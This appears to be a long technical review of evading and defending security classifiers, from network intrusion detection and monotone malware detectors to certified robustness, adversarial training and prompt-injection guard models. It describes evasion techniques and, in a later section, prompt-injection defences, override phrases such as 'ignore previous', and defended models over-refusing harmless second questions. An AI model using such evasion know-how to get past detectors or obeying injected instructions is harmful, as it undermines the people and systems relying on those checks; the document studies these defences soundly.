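Security researchers met this problem early in network monitoring. An intrusion detection system looks for attacks in a copy of the packets of data that computers send each other. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed how an attacker can make the monitor and the target reconstruct different text. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. An attacker can therefore send a packet that passes the monitor but expires before it reaches the target. If this packet supplies an X as the fourth letter of "delete" and a later packet supplies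 the real letter, a monitor that keeps the first version reads "delXte", while the target reads "delete".

Computers also differ in how they handle two packets that carry different data for the same position. Some keep the earlier version and some the later one, so a monitor can't determine what the target will read without information about the target's software. The monitor could check every possible reading, but two versions of each of 20 letters already give about a million. Ptacek and Newsham got attacks past all four commercial systems they tested.

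Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed putting a normaliser in the path of the traffic, where it can rewrite packets before the monitor and the target receive them. It forwards only one version of any overlapping data, and it can raise low hop counters so that packets don't expire between the monitor and the target. But raising the counters breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that maps a route by sending packets meant to expire. The normaliser also has to store data from every open connection, so an attacker can try to fill its memory.

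The same remedy works for the web filter. It should forward the decoded address it checked, and the server should not decode it again.

### Classifiers that padding can't fool

Attackers often hide harmful content by adding innocent content, as the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game did. A *monotone* classifier rules this out. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature in x′ is at least as large as in x. The classifier's score f is monotone if

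x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The simplest example is a weighted sum with no negative weights. Adding features to a file cannot lower its score, so a file already above the threshold stays above it.

This protects against added content only if adding content can never lower a feature's value. "The program reads this file" meets that condition because extra code can't undo the reading, but "the share of the file that looks random" doesn't, because padding can reduce it.

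In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) kept features that an attacker can easily change in at most one direction, on or off. Malware can easily read an extra file, but it may stop working if it no longer reads a file it needs. A trusted digital signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so they recorded its absence as the suspicious feature. They dropped features that attackers can change freely, such as the internet addresses a program contacts.

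Incer and colleagues had to merge some features to make them safe. If each packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) had its own feature, a malware author could easily switch one feature off and another on by swapping packers. The merged feature records only whether the program uses any packer.

They tested the classifier at five dates, on files newer than those used for training. The monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average with 1.0% false positives, compared with 74.6% and 0.9% for an ordinary classifier with all the features. The gap of about 13 points reflects both the dropped features and the monotone constraint itself.

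Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a file if either classifier flagged it. With thresholds that kept the combined false positive rate at about 1%, the monotone classifier caught 56% of malware and the two together caught 73%. An attacker limited to the easy changes can't get any of that 56% through, but there is no such guarantee for the other 17%.

The paper defines its counting features as "at least" a certain number of file operations, which extra operations can't switch off. But its list of important features includes names such as FileWrittenCountFeature_2_4, which look like ranges. If any feature recorded "two to four files written", a program could switch it off by writing more files, so the definition is worth checking before anyone relies on the guarantee.

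Microsoft adopted the idea in its Defender antivirus in late 2018. Its monotone models detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Defender runs both. Microsoft said one monotone model protected about 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught. Its monotone models ignore signatures, and the company reported that some malware writers had obtained trusted signing certificates by impersonating real businesses, which Incer and colleagues had presumed infeasible.

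Monotone classifiers can also classify a program while it runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, new lines in a program's activity log can only raise the probability that it is malicious, so later harmless activity can't hide an earlier attack. However, a harmless program's score can't fall either, which may lead to false alarms when the program runs for a long time.

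None of this stops an attacker who removes a suspicious feature or achieves the same goal by other means. Incer and colleagues aimed to force attackers into those changes, which take more effort.

### Properties that hold for every input

Monotonicity is a *global* property, because it covers all possible inputs, including malware that nobody has written yet. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained classifiers with up to five such properties:

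- Monotonicity covers features that should only raise, or only lower, the score.
- Stability limits how far a change to one feature can move the score.
- High confidence means that changing any one cheap feature can't rescue an input that the classifier rates at least 98% likely to be malicious.
- Redundancy means that an attacker has to change cheap features in more than one group to rescue such an input.
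- Small neighbourhood limits how far small changes to all the features can move the score.

Training alternates with a search for violations. In one example, the classifier detects web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. A solver finds that the classifier rates a page with one background worker as more suspicious than an otherwise identical page with three. Training continues under a constraint that forbids this ordering, and the solver searches again. Because the solver covers all possible inputs, finding no more violations proves the property.

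The results below are for detecting spam accounts on Twitter. The logic ensemble, Chen and colleagues' own type of classifier, is a sum of if-then rules.

| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no required property | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| XGBoost, monotone | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Logic ensemble, monotone | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Logic ensemble, all five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |

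XGBoost loses far less from monotonicity here than the 13 points that Incer and colleagues lost. The guarantee is also narrower, because it covers only six of the 15 features and the classifier still uses others that a spammer can change freely. The logic ensembles took a median of 29 hours to train, compared with about a minute for the ordinary model.

In detecting cryptocurrency mining, a classifier with four of the properties still caught every malicious page, but its false positive rate was 3.2%, compared with 0.3% for ordinary XGBoost. Chen and colleagues describe the loss of performance as modest, but if one page in 100 were malicious, precision would fall from about 77% to 24%.

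A proved property can also be too weak to matter. For spam accounts, the stability property allows a change in one cheap feature to move the score by up to 8. If the score is in log odds, that could lower an account's estimated probability of being spam from 99.9% to 25%. The high-confidence property is much stricter for the accounts it covers.

### Random noise and random deletion

Most certificates are *local*. They concern one input, and prove that its verdict can't change under modifications up to a stated size. A widely used method, *randomised smoothing*, turns an ordinary classifier into one that votes:

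1. Make many randomly altered copies of the input.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on each copy.
3. Give the verdict that most copies receive.
4. Estimate a lower limit on that verdict's true share of the vote, since the copies are only a sample.
5. Convert that limit into a certified radius, the largest change that can't overturn the vote.

The last step works because two similar inputs produce similar collections of altered copies, so their votes can't differ by much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the formula for images. Each copy adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. If the winning verdict's share is at least p, and there are two possible verdicts, the radius is

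r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values.

Adding 0.3 to a byte of a program makes no sense, and inserting one byte shifts every byte after it. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, therefore make the copies by deleting bytes at random, and measure changes by edit distance in bytes.

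Suppose the method deletes each byte with probability p_del and flags a share μ of the copies of a malicious file. The attacker then replaces r bytes. Imagine making the same random deletions in the original and the altered file. With probability p_del^r, they remove all r replaced bytes, which leaves two identical copies. The flagged share can therefore fall by at most 1 − p_del^r, and the file stays flagged as long as

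μ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ 1/2.

Random deletion can remove inserted bytes too, so copies of a padded file can match copies of the original. Huang, Marchant and colleagues proved that the same bound covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements. If the method deletes 99.5% of the bytes, the certified radius is 101 bytes when it flags 90% of the copies and 138 bytes, the maximum at that deletion rate, when it flags all of them.

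They applied the method to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The last column gives the largest radius the formula allows.

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
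| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The median radius is at or near its limit in every row, so a more confident classifier would hardly increase it. A larger radius requires deleting more bytes, but when 99.9% are deleted, the classifier receives only one byte in a thousand and loses 15 points of accuracy. The loss of accuracy also depends on the data. On a second set of files, deleting 99% of the bytes cut accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

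Defenders can get larger certificates for malware by flagging a file when only a small share of its copies look malicious. In this way, Huang, Marchant and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy. By the formula, a radius of that size corresponds to flagging a file when about 5% of its copies look malicious. Harmless files then get much smaller certificates, but few attackers want a harmless file flagged.

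These radii are small compared with real changes to malware. The median radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a file, and four of the six published attacks tested made changes well beyond the certified distance. Four of the six attacks still succeeded less often against the smoothed classifier than against ordinary MalConv, so the method may help beyond the distance it can certify.

A certificate can use other distances. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) measures changes to the tree of objects inside a PDF and keeps the allowed distance small to limit false positives.

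### Voting over chunks

A simpler certificate needs no randomness. The defender cuts a file into chunks, classifies each one separately, and goes with the majority. Suppose 70 of 100 chunks get the verdict "malicious" and 30 get "harmless". An attacker who overwrites k chunks can switch at most k votes, so at least 70 − k still say "malicious" and at most 30 + k say "harmless". The majority holds if

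70 − k > 30 + k,

which means k < 20. Changing up to 19 chunks therefore can't alter the verdict, since the vote would be at worst 51 to 49. With 20 chunks the attacker could force a tie.

The argument assumes that a change to one chunk leaves the others alone. Overwriting bytes satisfies this, but inserting them may not. Take a file ABCDEFGHIJKL in chunks of four:

| Change | Chunks |
|---|---|
| None | ABCD, EFGH, IJKL |
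| Replace A with X | XBCD, EFGH, IJKL |
| Insert X at the start | XABC, DEFG, HIJK, L |

The insertion alters every chunk, whereas the replacement alters only one, so a single inserted byte could in principle change all 100 votes in the 100-chunk file. Most chunks would probably keep their verdicts, but the proof no longer guarantees that they will.

Appending content leaves the original chunks unchanged, but an attacker who adds 40 harmless chunks turns a vote of 70 to 30 into a tie.

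Huang, Marchant and colleagues criticise a similar malware detector, developed at about the same time as theirs, for assuming fixed-width inputs, and say that many published attacks easily violate its assumption about what attackers change. A defender can reduce the problem by placing chunk boundaries according to content, such as at the start of each function, so that an insertion affects only nearby chunks. To deal with appended chunks, the defender can flag any file with at least 51 chunks classified as malicious, however many harmless ones it has. This rule is monotone in that number, but long harmless files have more chances to reach 51 by mistake.

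### A certificate that doesn't follow from its formula

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to 2,381 features of Windows programs instead of to their bytes. The method divides the features into groups, sets a random 20% of the groups to zero, and adds noise to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. The verdict is the majority vote over 50 copies altered this way. They tested the method with a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what the program does, and concluded that these transformations "significantly degrade" an ordinary classifier.

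Their tables don't support that conclusion.

| Malicious test files | Ordinary classifier's recall | Smoothed classifier's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.77% | 99.87% |
| Rewritten by the tool | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, plus 10% noise in the features | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, plus 40% noise in the features | 84.14% | 99.60% |

Rewriting the files left the ordinary classifier's recall at 99.80%, and the paper's own text says that the transformations alone changed little. The recall fell only when Giri and colleagues added noise to the features afterwards. That noise doesn't correspond to a change in any working program, and it resembles the noise in the smoothed classifier's training data. The experiment shows that training on a kind of noise helps a classifier tolerate it. (The text also gives the recalls at 40% noise as 86.97% and 99.62%, which come from the test without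 rewritten files.)

Another experiment corrupted raw bytes given to MalConv. At 40% corruption, the ordinary model's recall rose to 100% but its accuracy fell to 65.5%, because it flagged almost everything. Corruption at this level would cause false alarms but would not help malware get through.

A more basic flaw is that Giri and colleagues compute the certificate with the formula r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), which requires noise on every feature in every copy. But their method leaves a given feature unchanged, neither zeroed nor noised, in 72% of copies (0.8 × 0.9). Suppose the underlying classifier flags a file only if one feature is at least 1, and a file's value is exactly 1. At least 72% of copies vote "malicious", so with σ = 0.3 and enough copies the formula gives a radius of at least 0.17. Lowering the feature to 0.99, well within that radius, changes the vote in the unchanged 72% and overturns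 the verdict.

Even a valid certificate of this kind would cover a region of feature space, and the study doesn't check that the rewritten files stay inside it. One of the standard features is file size in bytes, so adding a single byte changes that feature by 1, while the certified radius can't exceed about 0.3 with 50 copies at this noise level. The paper describes no rescaling of the features that would make such a change smaller. It therefore doesn't prove its claim that the verdict is stable whatever the rewriting tool does.

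### What a valid certificate secures

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A mathematically sound certificate guarantees that the verdict can't change within a given distance, but the verdict may already be wrong. In the chunk vote, malware that confines its harmful code to 10 of 100 chunks might be judged harmless by 90 votes to 10. The system would then certify that verdict against changes to as many as 39 chunks. Cullen and colleagues also point out that a classifier that gives every input the same verdict can certify all of them.

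A certificate for one kind of distance may also guarantee little under another. If the certified radius is a straight-line distance of 0.25 in a space of 2,381 features, an attacker who can change all the features at once needs to move each by only about 0.005 to reach the edge. Certificates can help attackers too, because showing where no evasion exists narrows their search. Cullen and colleagues would show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

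They agree with the objection that partial protection is still an improvement, but they worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences, which would make certificates "security theater".

A stronger reply is that defenders can use certificates to evaluate a classifier on labelled test files, without treating the certificate on an incoming file as a sign of safety. Count the malicious test files that the classifier both flags and certifies at radius r, and call their share the certified recall. Then

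certified recall ≤ worst-case recall within r ≤ recall under any tested attack within r.

Suppose a classifier flags 950 of 1,000 malicious files, and 900 of those verdicts are certified not to change under any attack within a 128-byte limit. The best attack found within that limit gets 30 of the 950 files through. Worst-case recall within 128 bytes is then between 90% and 92%. Searching for attacks without certification would give only the upper figure. Certified recall counts only malicious files that are both flagged and certified, so malware that already evades the classifier counts as a miss, and a classifier that calls everything harmless has a certified recall of zero even though it certifies every file.

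The main result in *RS-Del*, a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, is close to this measure. It counts only files that the classifier judges correctly, but it pools malicious and harmless files.

This reply addresses the complaint that a certificate can accompany a wrong verdict, but not the other complaints. Certified recall on a test set predicts future performance only if attackers start from similar files, which is why Chen and colleagues prefer properties that hold for every input. Certified recall also doesn't measure robustness to larger changes. The attacks in *EXE-Bench* can alter far more than 128 bytes, and all six certifiable versions of MalConv in that benchmark were less robust than the original.

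## Whether robustness costs ordinary accuracy

Defences against evasion often lower ordinary accuracy, but not always. Incer and colleagues' monotone malware classifier caught about 13 percentage points less malware than an ordinary one. But five of the six guard models that Pinneri and Louizos trained on paraphrases became more accurate, and in EXE-Bench, the decision trees with the highest robustness score were also among the most accurate classifiers. How much accuracy a defender loses depends on what evidence the classifier can use and how easily an attacker can change that evidence.

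### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give a simple mathematical example in which the loss is unavoidable. Every input belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1. The classifier sees two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

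With p = 95%, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A developer who cares only about ordinary accuracy will use the average and mostly ignore the reliable feature.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, which is twice η. Shifting the weak features by this much towards the wrong class changes their means from 0.03y to −0.03y, so their average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

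Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have the best of both. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

(p / (1 − p)) × δ.

With p = 95%, the multiplier is 19.

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature achieves the accuracies in the first row. Raising ordinary accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers accuracy under attack by at least 76 points.

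The proof works because the attack makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. Suppose a classifier has 99% ordinary accuracy and the reliable feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs. The classifier is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, so it gets at least four fifths of that 5% right. To do so, it must follow the weak features when they conflict with the reliable one. Under attack, they conflict on 95% of inputs, because the reliable feature is right and the weak ones now point the wrong way. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the ordinary conflicts, so it gets at most a fifth of them right, or 19% of all inputs. On the other 5%, all the features point the wrong way. The classifier could get some of those right only by making more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which would lower the total.

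More training data wouldn't help, since the limit holds for every possible classifier. It would help if the attacker were weaker. If the largest shift is 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time.

### Evidence that is cheap or costly to fake

In a scam filter, the weak features are details that a scammer can change without spoiling the scam, such as the greeting, the punctuation and most of the wording. The reliable feature is something the scam can't work without, such as a way for the victim to pay. Each weak feature adds a little accuracy on an untampered test set. Padding defeated Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter because the filter relied on weak features.

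A developer can't tell from ordinary training data which evidence is hard to fake, because that depends on the attacker's circumstances. How hard it is can also change, as Microsoft found when some malware authors obtained trusted signatures.

The theorem lets the attacker alter inputs of both classes, whereas a scammer alters only scams. The same reasoning then gives a limit in terms of false alarms. If the attack makes the weak features of malicious inputs look exactly like those of benign ones, then

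recall under attack ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × false positive rate.

With p = 95%, a classifier that flags 1% of benign inputs catches at most 19% of malicious inputs under attack, however high its ordinary recall is. To catch 95% of them, it has to flag at least 5% of benign inputs. The next table applies three rules to the example, with precision calculated for a setting where one input in 100 is malicious.

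| The classifier flags an input if | Ordinary recall | False positive rate | Precision | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weak features look malicious | 99.9% | 0.1% | 88% | 0.1% |
| The reliable feature looks malicious | 95% | 5% | 16% | 95% |
| Either looks malicious | over 99.9% | 5.1% | 16% | 95% |

The third rule loses no ordinary recall, so the only drawback of its robustness is more false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign inputs, its accuracy is 97.4%, compared with 99.9% for the first rule. This small difference understates the problem, because at a realistic base rate five out of six alarms would be false.

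The limit is looser when the evidence that attackers can't easily fake is more accurate. If the reliable feature were right 99.9% of the time, the multiplier would be 999, and a classifier could catch 99.9% of malicious inputs under attack with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### When the classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off isn't inherent. They call two classes *r-separated* if every input in one is at least a distance 2r from every input in the other. For malicious and benign inputs, their classifier computes

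f(x) = (distance from x to the nearest benign input − distance from x to the nearest malicious input) / 2r

and flags x if f(x) is positive. An attacker who moves a malicious input by less than r leaves it less than r from the malicious class and more than r from the benign class, so the verdict stays the same. The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and also robust to any change smaller than r.

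Yang and colleagues measured the separation between classes in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard attacks on this dataset change each pixel by at most 0.031. The other three datasets also had enough separation, once they set aside a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

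Both theorems are correct, but they make different assumptions.

| | Tsipras and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Do the classes overlap? | Yes, because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features can take any value | No, they are at least 2r apart |
| How large is the attack? | Large enough to swap the weak features of the two classes | Less than half the gap between the classes |
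| What follows? | High ordinary accuracy rules out robustness | A perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists |

Developers may not be able to build such a classifier even though it exists, because it needs the distance to every possible member of each class and they have only a sample. Separation within a sample is also weak evidence that a classifier can be accurate on new examples. Randomly labelled photographs would still be separated by class as long as no two were nearly identical, but no classifier could predict the labels of new ones. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy beyond the datasets.

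They also give evidence that some of the loss came from the training methods of the time. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was 93.8% accurate on test images and 0% accurate under attack. A network trained to resist the attack was 83.5% accurate on test images and 43.5% accurate under attack. It classified 99.8% of its ordinary training images correctly, so the problem was generalizing to new images. A standard remedy is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised one robust network's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. But on CIFAR-10, the most accurate robust network with dropout was still seven points less accurate on test images than the ordinary network.

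Whether a security classifier can separate the classes depends on its input. A detector that receives only the sentence "Forward the last invoice to this address" must classify it the same way whether the user typed it or an attacker planted it in a web page, so no training method can make it right in both cases. If the detector also receives a trustworthy record of where the sentence came from, it can distinguish the two cases.

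### Ignoring a change that matters

A classifier can also be too stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies *excessive invariance*, in which the classifier's verdict stays the same even though a change to the input has changed the correct label.

The problem arises when a developer uses a distance, such as the number of words changed, to decide which changes the classifier should ignore. Adding "not" to a scam message can make it harmless, while rewriting ten words of the greeting leaves the scam intact. If the classifier ignores every change of up to ten words, it will also ignore the added "not", but if the limit is low enough to exclude the "not", the classifier gives no protection against the rewritten greeting.

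A better distance would put every input closer to inputs with the same correct label than to inputs with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could give a new input the label of its nearest labelled example.

Researchers demonstrated excessive invariance on handwritten digits. One classifier had a proof that its test-set accuracy would stay at or above 87% if an attacker changed each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand, within that limit, to look like different digits. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the 50 images. The proof was sound, but it relied on the original label being correct for every image within the limit.

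Robust classifiers did worse than an undefended network on images altered enough to change their correct label. On automatically altered digits of this kind, the undefended network matched people's labels 51% of the time and one robust model 8% of the time. The ordinary test set didn't reveal this weakness because its tidy, centred digits don't include such borderline cases.

Attackers could exploit the same weakness in a security classifier. If a developer trains a payment filter to ignore small edits to genuine invoices, a fraudster can take a genuine invoice and change only the account number.

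The choice of limit therefore needs a reason based on the content. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025), which uses datasets that include malware and payment fraud, sets the limit at the size of change at which attacks on an ordinary random forest succeed about 10% of the time. The paper presents this as an improvement on limits that earlier researchers chose arbitrarily. The method is systematic, but it measures how fragile the forest is, not whether a change of that size preserves the correct label.

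### Training on the worst input found

*Adversarial training* puts the attacker's search inside the training process. Ordinary training picks the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the training items. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst version of each item instead:

minimise over θ the average of max_{x′ ∈ E(x)} ℓ(x′, y; θ),

where y is the correct label and E(x) is the equivalence set. (Tsipras and colleagues write it with a limit on the size of the change in place of the equivalence set.) In practice, training repeats two steps:

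1. **Inner search:** for each item in a small batch, look for the version on which the current model does worst.
2. **Outer update:** adjust the model's parameters to reduce its loss on the versions found.

For a security classifier, it usually makes sense to search only over versions of malicious items. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in the example with one reliable feature, adversarial training makes a linear classifier ignore all the weak features, which leaves it 95% accurate with or without the attack.

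The search has to be repeated because each update changes which version is worst. Suppose a spam filter gives "meeting" a weight of −2 and "agenda" a weight of −1.5, so both words make a message look innocent. A developer who trains on a fixed list of spam padded with "meeting" will push that word's weight up towards zero, and a spammer can then switch to "agenda". Repeating the search after the update would have found "agenda". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) makes the same objection to training on attacks borrowed from similar networks, because a fresh search against the trained network still reliably finds inputs that fool it.

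The inner search in adversarial training rarely finds the true worst case, and a model trained with a weak search may resist only weak attacks. The training also covers only the changes that the developer included.

Early results on images suggested that robustness generally reduces ordinary accuracy. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller changes could fool the more accurate ones. Tsipras and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on half ordinary and half adversarial images. It was 84.7% accurate on ordinary images and 37.6% accurate under attack, compared with 79.6% and 41.9% for a network trained only on adversarial images, so the mixture recovered some ordinary accuracy but lost some robustness. With very few training images, however, adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy, because the altered images served as extra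 data. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, and none of them involved a security classifier.

### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

Robust training can shift all of a classifier's scores up or down. If the threshold stays the same, the shift may look like a loss of accuracy even when the classifier distinguishes the classes as well as before.

Comparing a filter's results at the same threshold before and after robust training may not show whether the training made it worse. Suppose a filter flags 1% of benign inputs and 90% of malicious ones, and after robust training it flags 4% and 92% at the same threshold. The developer then raises the threshold until the false positive rate is back to 1%. If recall is now 89%, the training did little damage and the old threshold was wrong for the new scores, but if recall is 70%, the filter has become worse.

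*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) avoids this problem by setting a separate threshold for each version of the detector AdvDA, at false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. AdvDA converts Windows programs into images and classifies the images. Its developers retrain it every month on older malware plus 500 recent labelled files to keep up with drift. The tests covered malware from August to December 2024.

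Li, Akil and Bertino used two attacks and trained versions of the detector against each. The first has full access to the model and changes the image's pixels without checking whether any working program would produce the result. The second, MalGuise, has access only to the detector's score. It changes the program itself by surrounding its function calls with code that has no effect.

| Trained on | Large pixel shifts succeeded | Rewriting succeeded | Recall on unaltered malware | Hours of preparation per month |
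|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small pixel shifts | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Large pixel shifts | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Rewritten recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Rewritten recent and older malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Robustness to one attack didn't carry over to the other. Training on rewritten programs gave no protection against pixel shifts. Training on pixel shifts had little effect on robustness to rewriting, and the small differences in the table are well within the month-to-month variation. The likely reason is that the pixel attack makes slight changes everywhere in the image, while rewriting makes larger changes in a few places.

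Robustness didn't carry over to larger changes of the same kind either. Training on small pixel shifts cut the success rate of equally small shifts from 100% to 3.2%, but shifts four times as large still succeeded 75.9% of the time.

The researchers generated the list of rewritten programs only once, by attacking the undefended detector. Training on the recent programs in that list still cut the success rate of a new search from 12.9% to 5.1%, so a fixed list can help against new attacks of the same type. This was a fairly easy test, though, since the attack already failed 87% of the time without any defence.

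Adding rewritten recent malware to the training data lowered recall by 0.3 points. Adding rewritten older malware too lowered recall by another 39 points, but reduced the attack's success rate by only two more. Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that the rewritten older files resembled neither ordinary malware nor the new malware in the test. If so, most of the loss would be a result of poor training data, not an unavoidable effect of robustness.

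The version with the lowest success rate for rewriting attacks is also the worst detector. It catches 31.3% of malware before any attack, so it can't catch more than that afterwards. The undefended version would do worse under attack only if rewriting let more than 55% of the files it flags escape detection.

The measured attack success rates are probably lower than they would be for malware in general. To compare all versions on the same files, the study attacked only malware that every version had flagged, which tends to be the easiest to detect. For one month and threshold, that left 54 files.

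### False alarms from words and positions

Robust training can reduce a defence's performance on harmless inputs, and so can learning to react to superficial features that happened to be common in the training attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested this second cause for prompt injection, where training attacks often come late in the prompt and contain phrases such as "ignore previous".

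They first tested two language models on prompts that each contained two harmless exam questions. They ran the models with and without StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore injected instructions. The results below are for MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects.

| Model and defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
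| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defended models seem to treat a request's late position in the input as a sign of attack. This has some basis, because many injections look like a second request, and refusing it is a mistake only if the user wrote both. But position is a poor indicator of who wrote the text.

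The second test examined how five guard models respond to trigger words, which are words common in attacks. It compared the models' false alarms on 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts with those on 113 harmless prompts that contain trigger words, and then removed the words from the 113.

| Guard model | Ordinary prompts flagged | Prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
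| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li, Yu and colleagues' results don't support their broad claim that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50 points, both in guard models and in models with StruQ or SecAlign. Only ProtectAI and Lakera Guard show a gap that large, and it comes from comparing the first two columns, which use different prompts. Comparing the last two columns is fairer and gives an effect of 1 to 30 points. Most of Lakera Guard's false alarms remained after the trigger words were removed, so something else about those prompts must have caused them.

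The paper also claims that the defences do badly on unfamiliar topics, but five of the six average accuracies it gives as evidence match those from the two-question test. Position may therefore have caused this drop too, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of unfamiliar topics.

Each guard model ran at a single threshold, and their false positive rates weren't matched, so a higher threshold might remove many of the false alarms from FMOPS and Deepset. The choice of threshold wouldn't explain ProtectAI's 30-point gap, because its threshold was the same for prompts with and without the trigger words.

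False alarms of this kind may add very little robustness, since an attacker can avoid a suspicious phrase more easily than an honest user who doesn't know about it. Consistent with this, Nasr and colleagues found that the Protect AI detector disrupted many ordinary tasks and still failed against the adaptive search. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest training on harmless prompts that look like attacks, which would make the trigger words weaker evidence of an attack. They leave open how many real attacks the defence would then miss.

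## Choosing and reporting a classifier inside a larger security system

Few security teams rely on a classifier alone. Other filters check the same input, people review some verdicts, and the software behind the classifier limits what an input can do after the classifier accepts it. A buyer therefore needs to know how a classifier's errors affect the whole system. Gmail's attachment scanner, for example, came to depend on a model that was accurate on ordinary files but easy to fool deliberately.

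### The file-type model in Gmail

Running every malware detector on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. Gmail instead scans attachments in three stages, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*:

1. A fast scan looks for signs of known malware.
2. File-type classifiers work out what kind of file it is.
3. A scanner that specialises in that kind of file examines it more closely.

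One classifier in the second stage is Magika, an open-source neural network from Google. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Gmail added it because it had higher precision and recall than existing tools on many important file types. *Magika* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, estimates that the model sends several million samples a day to Microsoft Office malware scanners that would not otherwise have received them. Magika's developers did not claim that it could withstand attacks, and they invited other researchers to look for inputs that fool it.

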